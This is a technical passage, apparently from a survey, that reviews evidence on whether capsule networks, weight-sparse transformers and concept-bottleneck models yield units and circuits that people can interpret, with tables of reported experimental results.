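The fourth layer of the main network thus had about six working capsules, of which three or four were active for a typical image. Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that a tree with fewer active capsules than classes can't carry separate information about each class. This seems slightly too strong, because six capsules that switch on and off independently could form 64 patterns. But the networks didn't need such patterns to recognise 99.2% of ordinary digits. Each capsule outputs eight numbers, and a network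 can encode the digit in those numbers without building a tree.

Capsules stay dead because the corrections they receive in training shrink along with their outputs and weights. A capsule with output u sends the vote Wu to a parent. Training changes the matrix W in proportion to u, and the correction that reaches u is proportional to W. Suppose u and W are single numbers and the error signal at the vote is 1. If both are 0.5, each receives a correction of 0.5 times the learning rate. If both are 0.01, the corrections are 50 times smaller, and if both are zero, neither ever changes. Mitterreiter and colleagues recorded the lengths of capsules throughout training and found that a capsule that had reached zero remained there. The digit capsules avoid this because the training objective acts directly on their lengths.

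The 2017 squashing function would make this worse, because it shrinks a length of 0.1 to 0.01, but capsules died even with the gentler version that Mitterreiter and colleagues used, which shrinks it only to 0.095. The softmax probably contributes, because it divides each lower capsule's output among the parents, and some parents may receive very little. Mitterreiter and colleagues say that attention, which normalises in the other direction, doesn't have this problem. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) also attributes the failure of stacked routing layers to vanishing training signals. It proposes a new routing algorithm, then simplifies it until no routing loop is left.

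If routing starves some capsules, a network with fixed, equal couplings should do better because it uses all its weights. Mitterreiter and colleagues report affNIST results for 21 architectures, and equal couplings gave higher accuracy in every case, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The best network with learned routing reached 88% accuracy, and the same architecture with equal couplings reached 92%.

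They cite the CIFAR-10 results as further support, but their figures don't provide it. Learned routing matched equal couplings in two of the 21 architectures they list for CIFAR-10 and beat them in the other 19. Three of the networks with equal couplings scored between 13% and 21%, where guessing would give 10%. So networks don't, in general, classify better without routing. Learned routing also did worse in deeper networks, where the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79% with two routing layers to 43% with six.

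### What happens when the couplings are replaced

If a network relied on its couplings to assign parts to wholes, replacing them with meaningless values should greatly reduce its accuracy. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested this with five routing algorithms. They attached a capsule layer to a standard convolutional network and trained it with the normal couplings, with equal ones, or with random ones drawn between 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows each version's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

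| Routing algorithm | Equal couplings | Random couplings | 3 routing passes | 10 routing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (the 2017 design) | 90.86 | 91.09 | 88.41 | 86.49 |
| Expectation-maximisation (2018) | 93.03 | 93.17 | 92.56 | 92.35 |
| Optimisation-based | 93.39 | 93.31 | 93.16 | 92.32 |
| Group-equivariant | 91.36 | 91.27 | 91.51 | 90.29 |
| Attention-based | 93.20 | 93.08 | 70.27 | 42.57 |

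Only the group-equivariant algorithm beat the meaningless couplings, and its 0.15-point lead is well within the variation between runs. Ten passes were worse than three for every algorithm, which is awkward for anyone who wants to interpret the couplings, because more passes make them sharper and so more like the branches of a tree.

Routing didn't help with changes of viewpoint either. Paik and colleagues trained networks on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested them on digits at any angle. The 2017 design got 59.1% right with three routing passes and 61.7% with equal couplings. On off-centre digits, it got 96.4% right with routing and 99.0% without.

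In a more direct test, networks were trained with routing to recognise toys photographed from many angles, then switched to equal couplings. The accuracy of the 2017 design went from 91.1% to 91.4% after the switch, so it didn't need the couplings it had been trained with.

Paik and colleagues then looked at how often routing changes the answer. They compared two predictions from a partly trained capsule network, one based on the sum of the votes for each digit before routing and the other on the total coupling each digit had received by the end. Both were right for 95.75% of the images and both wrong for 2.50%, so only one was right for the remaining 1.75%. Routing seems mostly to strengthen the digit that was already ahead.

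It is fair to object that the convolutional network may have done most of the processing. For the 2017 design, Paik and colleagues averaged its features over all positions before they reached the capsules, which may have left few separate parts to route. But other experiments without this averaging also found little or no benefit from routing. *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (2019) reports that removing routing harms neither generalisation nor robustness to distortion. In *RobCaps* (2023), a deeper successor called DeepCaps performed between 0.05 points worse and 1.2 points better without routing across the clean and distorted test sets.

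Even the original experiments give mixed results. Without the reconstruction objective, Sabour and colleagues measured an error of 0.34% on ordinary digits with one routing pass, which leaves the couplings equal, and 0.35% with three. With the objective, three passes reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25%. The error fell much more on pairs of overlapping digits, from 7.5% to 5.2%. This is the best evidence in favour of routing, because the network has to decide which stroke belongs to which digit.

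### Where the robustness of 2017 came from

The most persuasive result of 2017 was that a capsule network outperformed a convolutional network on affNIST, which suggested that capsules had learned how parts relate to wholes regardless of viewpoint. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) investigated which components were responsible. They identified five differences between the two designs: the matrices that turn capsules into votes, the routing, the squashing function, the classification objective and the reconstruction objective. They then removed or replaced these one at a time.

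They also tried a better convolutional network. The 2017 network passes its features at all positions to fully connected layers. Theirs uses *global average pooling*, a common step in image classifiers that averages each detector's response over the whole image, so a stroke's position matters less. The table compares the networks after training each to about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits.

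| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy on affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network of 2017 | 35.4 | 66% |
| Capsule network of 2017 | 13.5 | 79% |
| The same capsule network without routing | 13.5 | 81.8% |
| Convolutional network with global average pooling | 5.3 | 94.1% |

Much of the original gap came from the size of the detectors. Those in the capsule network covered 9 by 9 pixels, while those in the convolutional network covered 5 by 5. When Gu and colleagues gave the capsule network detectors of 5 by 5 pixels, its score dropped to 70%. (It was also about one point less accurate on undistorted digits than the convolutional network, so this comparison is slightly unfair to it.)

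The theory of capsules requires a separate matrix for each pairing of a part with a whole, but Gu and colleagues found that a capsule network was most robust without them. Their simplified network, which has no routing and uses the same matrices for all the part capsules, reached 93.6% on affNIST. Adding routing lowered this to 90.1%, and giving each part its own matrices, which let the network store a separate relation for each part, lowered it to 80.5%. They attribute the robustness to shared matrices having much the same effect as global average pooling.

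The original design again did better on overlapping digits, where routing raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.3% and separate matrices beat shared ones by almost seven percentage points. Gu and colleagues think routing and separate matrices help simply because they let the network fit more complicated patterns. Accuracy on the training images rose by a similar amount, which fits this explanation. A convolutional network with large detectors and fully connected layers reached 97.1%, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network. No single convolutional network was best on every task, since the one with global average pooling did badly on overlapping digits.

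Robustness isn't evidence that a network represents parts, because the most robust of these networks averages over positions and has no explicit parts.

### What made the digit capsules readable

Gu and colleagues also repeated the demonstration in which single entries of a digit capsule controlled stroke width or skew, and compared the capsule network with ordinary convolutional networks. Each convolutional network ends in 160 numbers, the same total as the ten digit capsules, and has a decoder that reconstructs the image.

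They wanted to know whether a change such as a rotation affects one entry of the vector or all of them. So they rotated an image by different amounts, measured how much each entry varied, and divided by the total to obtain shares pᵢ. Their compactness score is the divergence of these shares from equal ones, which for n entries is

K = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(n pᵢ)

With four entries, the measure is 0 if each accounts for an equal share of the variation, 0.45 if the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.39 if a single entry accounts for all of it.

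In the table, the "full decoder" receives all 160 numbers, and the "class decoder" receives only the 16 for the correct digit, as in 2017.

| Change to the image | Convolutional, full decoder | Convolutional, class decoder | Convolutional, class decoder and squashing | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0325 | 0.0031 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.0016 | 0.0038 | 0.2010 | 0.0107 |
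| Vertical shift | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.3192 | 0.0464 |
| Size | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 0.0146 | 0.0026 |
| Horizontal shear | 0.0003 | 0.0058 | 0.0476 | 0.0098 |
| Vertical shear | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0506 | 0.0021 |

A decoder alone was not enough, since changing single entries hardly altered the picture with the full decoder. With the class decoder, the entries began to control visible properties, but the researchers had to change them by up to 8 in either direction for this to show, compared with 0.2 in the capsule network. By the compactness score, this plain convolutional network roughly matched the capsule network on rotation and vertical shear, did better on size and did worse on the other three.

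Adding the squashing function produced the highest scores on all six changes, between 5 and 24 times those of the capsule network. Gu and colleagues present this as a convolutional network that beats capsules, but they also say it is equivalent to a capsule network without routing. The result therefore suggests that vectors with a limited length are useful for readability. It counts against routing, which made the entries less readable.

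The highest score in the table is 0.32, far below the 2.77 (ln 16) that a property would score if it affected only one of the 16 entries. The entries are easier to name than those of an ordinary network, but most changes to the image still affect many of them.

The class decoder works because it changes the training objective so that the 16 numbers for a digit must describe how someone wrote that digit, without help from the rest of the vector. Training includes no such objective for the part capsules.

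### Whether later capsule designs do better

Sabour and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there are many ways to implement capsules and that they wanted to show only that one straightforward version works. Mitterreiter and colleagues acknowledge that they studied this version, but they expect similar problems wherever routing uses a softmax over parents. Their networks differed from the original in using other early layers, ten routing passes and learned starting logits, which are zero in the 2017 digit network. Because the learned starting logits are the same for every image, they may have made the routing more static.

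Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, tried to repair the couplings of the original design. They rounded each coupling between the part capsules and the predicted digit to one of a few levels, so that each image had a pattern, and counted the different patterns for each digit. In one trained network, 10,000 test images produced 8,147 patterns. They also calculated the entropy of the patterns, which would be log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, if 1,000 images of a digit all had different patterns. The trained networks averaged 9.53 bits, so nearly every image had its own pattern, which left too many for anyone to learn to read.

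This is compatible with the finding that routing is almost static, because the two measures differ in their sensitivity to small changes. The original design has 1,152 part capsules, and a slight change in any one of their couplings can create a new pattern but would hardly affect a standard deviation.

Renzulli and colleagues reduced the number of patterns by pruning. During training, they pushed weights that had little effect on the error towards zero, eventually removing 85.5% of the weights. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at 99.56%, while the entropy fell to 4.16 bits. The digit 9 went from 957 patterns to 9, and the digit 8 from 968 to 310. When the researchers overlaid all the images that shared a pattern, they found them similar. The 0s in a group, for example, had a similar tilt or position.

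Low entropy isn't good in itself, because a network with equal couplings has an entropy of zero. After one round of training, when the couplings were still almost equal, the entropy was only 1.83 bits. Routing sorts images into a few groups, with nine patterns for about a thousand 9s. This makes the couplings less specific to each image, and Mitterreiter and colleagues had already found that they weren't specific enough. The experiments also didn't test whether the part capsules in a pattern correspond to the strokes that the images share.

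Pruning worked less well on harder images. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the entropy fell from 5.18 to 3.15 bits, but accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 54.0%, which the paper counts as a minimal loss. More seriously, the gain almost disappeared when the researchers trained the network together with a decoder, which makes the entries of a digit capsule readable. They partly got around this by training the decoder afterwards, without changing the rest of the network, and changing an entry still altered the drawn digit in recognisable ways. Renzulli (2024) still defends this approach in *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks*, arguing that capsules with low entropy extract more concise and discriminative relations between parts and wholes.

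Other successors are more accurate but no longer route in the original sense. In *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing*, Zhao and Cheng (2021) have each group of capsules send several votes to a capsule in the next layer, and give more weight to groups whose votes agree. Their best network for photographs had an error of 7.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.9% for a convolutional network with more parameters. On toys seen from different angles the errors were 1.6% and 3.8%, while on photographs of house numbers the convolutional network was slightly more accurate. The weights on the groups add up to 1 over the inputs of each capsule, as in attention, so a part doesn't have to be assigned to one parent over another. The votes being compared also come from one small neighbourhood of the image, whereas the original idea was that votes from a nose and a mouth would agree about a face.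 The design's better accuracy is therefore only weak evidence about whether capsules form a hierarchy of parts.

The original design is also hard to test on realistic images because of its size. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that its separate matrices need 1.5 million weights for handwritten digits and 44 billion for ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. In early 2023, the best capsule network they knew of on ImageNet, a later design with attention-based routing, classified 60.1% of the images correctly, compared with about 90% for the best transformers and convolutional networks.

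The stacked capsule autoencoder of Kosiorek and colleagues (2019) is a better candidate for the defence because it is designed to learn better capsules in the first layer, where Mitterreiter and colleagues found that every capsule was always active. It adds constraints to keep the capsules sparse and doesn't use iterative routing, so we can't assume that it has the capsule starvation or static couplings found in the 2017 design. In the comparison by Gu and colleagues, it scores 92.2% on affNIST, far above the 2017 capsule network but below the convolutional network with global average pooling. That score is a reason to take it seriously as a classifier, but we need a separate test of whether its capsules represent parts.

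Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of capsules, also moved away from routing. His 2021 GLOM proposal describes a different way a network might represent parts and wholes, and is meant to produce a parse tree for each image without routing. Mitterreiter and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had implemented it yet, so at that point there were no experimental results to compare with theirs.

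## Whether sparse weights yield circuits that people can follow

The designers of capsule networks chose in advance what each group of neurons should represent, but after training, many groups represented something else or nothing at all. The designers of weight-sparse transformers limit how many connections each neuron can have, without choosing what it should represent. After training, they look for the neurons that carry out a task. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the circuits they found this way were simple enough for a person to follow.

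### Zeroing weights and searching for circuits

Gao and colleagues trained models with the general design of GPT-2, most of which have eight layers and represent each token by 2,048 numbers, called channels. The training data was 35 billion tokens of Python code written by OpenAI's larger language models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. Simple code probably makes tidy circuits easier to find, but they didn't test by how much.

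After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix had the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05 and could keep two, only 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. A zero weight can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The number of weights kept falls over the first half of training for most models, and over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest, which end up with about one weight in 1,000. The program also leaves each neuron at least four non-zero weights, which makes neurons less likely to stop working altogether.

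The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A node in these circuits is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

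There are too many combinations of nodes to try them all, so the search gives each node an on-off switch and trains the switches. A node that is off keeps its average value over the training text, which is mean ablation. The search minimises

task loss + k × number of nodes left on

where k determines how strongly the search favours small circuits. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and every token, so a single circuit has to handle all examples of a task. The researchers ran the search 256 times for each model and task, with different settings.

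A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of 86% (e^−0.15) for the right continuation. Guessing between the two possible continuations gives a loss of 0.69. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit from the sparse model and left the rest intact, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

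Part of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring circuit size mainly by the number of edges. In a dense model, nearly every possible edge exists. Ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model but perhaps a dozen in a sparse one, even though both circuits have 20 nodes.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. It works in two steps:

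1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first layer read the token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the last token uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the last position, where it makes the matching closing quote more likely.

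Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens get 0. The quote's weight is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9), or 0.978. If the type is 1 for double quotes and −1 for single ones, the head outputs 0.978 or −0.978, and the sign determines the answer.

In this circuit the attention weight explains the output, because the researchers also know why the head attends to the quote, what it copies from there and how the model uses the result. The explanation is simpler because the head's query seems to be the same for every text. When the researchers replaced the query with a constant across ordinary code, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant captures most of what the query does.

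The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could understand such a circuit by following the edges, without starting from a task. But only some of its nodes had the same meaning in all the code they checked, so a person following the edges would also find nodes with other functions.

### Counting brackets

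Another task is to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit as follows:

1. The token for an opening bracket activates a few channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in an early layer gives all tokens nearly equal weight, so it outputs the average of the detectors. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the average is k / n.
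3. A head in a later layer uses this average as its query. If the average is high enough, the head turns on and makes the double bracket more likely.

The average falls as the text gets longer, which suggests two ways to make the model fail. The table illustrates them with a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
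| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The researchers tested the whole model, with nothing removed, on both kinds of text, and it made both mistakes. This is some of the best evidence for any circuit in the paper, because a circuit that got the right answers in a different way from the model would be unlikely to predict errors that nobody had looked for.

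Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is consistent with them counting brackets in the same way, but doesn't prove it, because other mechanisms that average over a text would also weaken as the text grew.

The three steps simplify what the search found. The researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in other layers, which had another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two of the remaining values to compensate. Some of the omitted parts seemed to duplicate the early head. Replacing the output of one such part with a multiple of the head's output raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, while deleting the part raised it by 0.004. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can also hide superposition, because it lets a researcher treat several nodes as one when they may have different functions elsewhere.

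Knowing when a node is active isn't enough to follow the bracket circuit, because the size of the average distinguishes flat lists from nested ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers allowed each node in a circuit only two values. The circuits still performed many tasks, though the results were noisy. Models of the same size with more non-zero weights generally did better on this test, even though their circuits were larger. A designer may therefore have to choose between fewer connections and nodes that are simply on or off.

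### How much of a model these circuits cover

Gao and colleagues only partly interpreted a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses the copied name to find that token and retrieve the type. Induction heads in ordinary transformers also work by copying a label to a neighbouring token and then searching for that label.

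The researchers chose these three circuits from 20 tasks because they looked simple. Each took about a day of work. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

Even so, the circuits are far more detailed than earlier ones. *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a defence of this research, compares them with the circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Each head has 64 channels, and that circuit doesn't explain the feedforward layers. In sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours that the essay describes as about as complex. The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from sparse weights. The essay also acknowledges that researchers will need new and stronger measures of interpretability.

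### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, a replication tested the method on models trained on simple English stories. Its author designed three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence that mentions one name
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names
- ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes instead of edges, so the main result doesn't depend entirely on how Gao and colleagues measured size. The circuits also looked understandable. In one, a node responded to the gender of the first name and made the wrong pronoun less likely.

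The author then tried the search on a nonsense task, for which it should have found no circuit. The task was to continue the text with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had not learned to do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a typical probability of more than 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a behaviour that didn't exist before the search.

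Circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the whole model. In the whole model, one attention head attended mainly to the name when the model predicted a pronoun. The circuit for this task contained none of the head's queries or keys, so the head gave every token equal weight. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only value channels that were strong at names and close to zero elsewhere. If a name has a value of 10 and four other tokens have 0, an attention weight of 0.8 on the name gives 8, and equal weights give 2. Both results favour the same pronoun, but a person who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't attend mainly to the name.

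The author found that several nodes changed their function when the search removed the rest of the network. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but in the whole model its value at the end of a sentence did not indicate which type the sentence was. Someone who labeled this node based on the circuit would be wrong about its function in the whole model. Another node responded to women's names in the circuit and to men's names in the whole model. This change is less serious because the node could still separate the two groups of names.

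### Circuits that fail on new prompts

A clearer test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right next word is "him", meaning Leo. The author searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Two rules always work on such sentences. The first is to match the pronoun to the first name, and the second is to choose the opposite gender to the second name. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. With Leo and Samuel, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

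The largest model was right on 89% of the sentences with different genders and 81% of those with the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second name alone. Of 100 circuit searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss on the sentences used for the search. But many of the resulting circuits implemented the wrong rule, giving almost no probability to the right pronoun when the names had the same gender.

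Adding sentences with two men or two women would prevent this mistake. But a researcher can add such examples only after thinking of the alternative rule, and for a more complicated behaviour there may be many alternatives that nobody has considered.

The transformer's normalisation step may help small circuits to pass, because it rescales a vector to a standard size before the final prediction. Suppose the full model's vector has 5 in the direction of the right answer and 12 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 13, so after rescaling to length 1 it has 5/13, or about 0.38, in the right direction. A circuit that contributes only 1 in the right direction and nothing elsewhere still has 1 after rescaling, so it gives a stronger answer than the full model even though it contributed a fifth as much in that direction.

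To prevent this, the author kept the scaling factors from the whole model while searching. The circuits became much larger. They handled the same-gender sentences better in the largest model but worse in a smaller one. Fixing the normalisation step is therefore not enough to make the circuits faithful.

### What the replication counts against

The author concludes that the search method is flawed, not that sparse training is a bad idea. The replication set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The author now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task.

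The results cast more doubt on the 16-fold difference in size than on the string and bracket circuits. The 16-fold figure comes entirely from automated searches, which may have accepted small circuits that were not faithful to the model. The researchers also used the bracket circuit to predict errors, which they then observed in the whole model. A circuit with the wrong rule for pronouns would have failed such a test.

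Yan and colleagues found another weakness when they used circuits to remove a behaviour. They trained their own weight-sparse version of GPT-2 Small and extracted circuits for four tasks. For two of the tasks, including the one with two names, removing the circuit hardly affected the model's preference for the right answer or even increased it. The model probably had other ways to do these tasks. However, only about 68% of its weights were zero, far fewer than in OpenAI's sparsest models, and it had no limit on how many units could be active. The result may therefore be weak evidence about much sparser models.

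Researchers who had seen similar failures in other work responded to the replication by suggesting a stricter search. To catch nodes whose effects cancel, the search would remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or train an adversary to find the subset whose removal does the most damage.

The researchers make the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of examples, because if it could choose a new subset for each sentence, it might exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. The replication's author wants to search for circuits that score well on a better measure of faithfulness, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

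### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, examines single weights across ordinary text and tries to describe when each one matters, rather than searching for circuits. In one sparse model, for example, one weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

The method sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads the text around these places and writes up to 100 short programs, each of which tests for a feature that the places might share. To see whether a description is accurate, the researchers restore the weight only where the description applies. If L₀ is the model's normal loss, L₋ its loss without the weight and L₁ its loss with the weight partly restored,

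recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

A description that covered the whole text would have a perfect recovery of 1 without explaining anything. The researchers therefore also restore the weight only where the description does not apply and calculate recovery again. They call this second value the inverse, and it should be close to zero for a good description. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

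Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. Restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only everywhere else instead lowers the loss to 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 and above the required 0.75. A random description that covers a fraction p of the text would score about p. Descriptions that apply to more than half of the text don't count, so a random one could hardly pass by luck.

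The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed the test on the text given to the language model, on a new sample, and under a stricter version with ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (the replication) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (the replication) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
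| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Under the strictest test, a weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a reliable description. An abstract with an earlier title, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones, which corresponds to the test with one new sample. Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared with further samples. (The abstract of the July version gives 12% to 31%, which matches none of the tests in the table.)

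A single weight usually has less effect in a dense model because many others contribute to the same output. If random variation hides that effect, even an accurate description will fail. The researchers found the same order when they compared weights with similar effects, but the dense models had very few weights with large effects. Some of the gap may therefore come from the method's difficulty in measuring small effects.

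The descriptions separate effects that are added together in a neuron's activity. One neuron in the story model responds strongly to verbs of speech such as "whispered". The researchers examined 20 of its 86 incoming weights. Some increase its activity at speech verbs, while others reduce it at verbs of thought such as "believed", or respond to commas and full stops.

The descriptions explain when a weight matters, but not what it does. They are also short tests on nearby tokens, so they can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, while one that could use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. Some weights that failed may therefore have a simple explanation that needs more context. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage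 points, though sparse models still had higher rates.

Under the strictest test, 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse Python model and 90% in the sparse story model had no reliable description. The paper says that most of the parameters in these models have an explanation if the zeros count as explained, which is true but not very informative, because a missing connection needs no explanation.

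### Other ways to make a network sparse

Weight-sparse models need far more computation than dense ones to train and use, partly because processors handle scattered weights slowly. An H100, a common AI processor, performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its circuits for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip, which has to handle scattered weights. Training also has to calculate corrections for the zero weights, in case any become nonzero again, so the zeros save little memory.

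More training doesn't solve this, because it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a more recent survey, still lists scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge.

Training an ordinary network and removing most of its weights afterwards would take less compute than training a sparse one from the start. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned an image transformer this way and found that its circuits grew slightly. They contained 7.3% of the attention heads and feedforward units in the dense network, and between 0.45 and 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned networks. The networks with 90% of their weights removed had lost almost all their accuracy. These results suggest that the number of zero weights matters less than whether the network learns its task while its weights are kept sparse, although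 a result for images may not apply to language.

Yan and colleagues had more success with a different shortcut, replacing each matrix of an existing model with two sparse ones. After they retrained the non-zero values, their version of GPT-2 Small predicted text about as well as the weight-sparse model they had trained from scratch (losses of 3.44 and 3.45). The converted model needed less than 1% as many training tokens, and removing its circuits weakened the behaviour on all four tasks.

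Another option is to limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. *Sparse Transformer* describes a small model for children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer, of which only eight can be active for each token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from limiting activity.

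The circuits in this model were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat". One of them represented hunger, and reversing its activity made unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. But each circuit accounts for the model's answer to only one prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work for every example of a task.

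### Bridges to dense models

Most people use dense models, and understanding a sparse model does not necessarily explain them. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' internal vectors before each attention and feedforward layer.

Training rewards accurate translation and combinations of the two models that give the same predictions as the dense model. In one such combination, the dense model runs the first few layers, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model finishes the calculation. Choosing between the models at eight places gives 256 combinations, but training uses only those that switch models once.

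The researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change for the dense model. In a test on code with a double-quoted string, they set the channel for quote type to the value it would have for single quotes. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another test, they changed a channel so that code ending in "return True" looked more like "while True", which needs a colon. A colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker.

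These results are promising, but they cover two simple behaviours in a four-layer model. They show that a channel in the sparse model can help researchers control the dense one. The dense model may still calculate the quote type differently, because the bridge only has to translate the result. To find out, researchers would have to translate several steps of a circuit and check each one in the dense model.

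In a summary of the work, Gao and colleagues say they hope to eventually interpret a whole model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In reply, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept in the paper that explanations of complex behaviour would be extremely large even if the method worked, and that people might need automated tools to understand them.

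## Whether built-in concepts, prototypes and specialised units keep their meaning

In weight-sparse transformers, researchers work out what a unit means after training. Some designers instead choose the meaning beforehand, by training the unit on labels or tying it to a stored image, or at least push each unit towards a single meaning. Training can undo these choices, as it did with capsules.

### Correcting a concept by hand

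The main claimed benefit of a concept bottleneck, f(g(x)), is that a person can correct a wrong score from g and get a better answer from f. Koh and colleagues simulated this on knee X-rays by replacing the network's scores with values that radiologists had recorded. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3, and replacing two of the ten scores reduced its error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

An ordinary network has no named concept scores to correct. Researchers can search for the concepts by training a simple classifier on the network's internal vectors, but this was less accurate than the bottleneck, with an average error of 0.68 against 0.53 on the X-ray concepts and 9% against 3% on bird attributes. The bottlenecks also relied less on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues trained the models on images that paired each bird species with its own type of background, then swapped the backgrounds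 for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottlenecks misclassified between 48% and 50%.

Corrections can also reveal that a score doesn't mean what its name suggests. In one X-ray network, Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels very little influence on training, and replacing the network's scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate. For example, the network might output 1.4 for "bone spur" instead of the true value of 1 when the joint is also badly worn, and f might learn to treat the extra 0.4 as a sign of severe disease. Correcting the score to 1 would then remove that information and make the grade less accurate.

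Networks with similar accuracy can respond quite differently to corrections. Corrections helped less when f was a single layer of weights, the easiest kind to read, than when it had three layers. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

### Scores that carry more than their names

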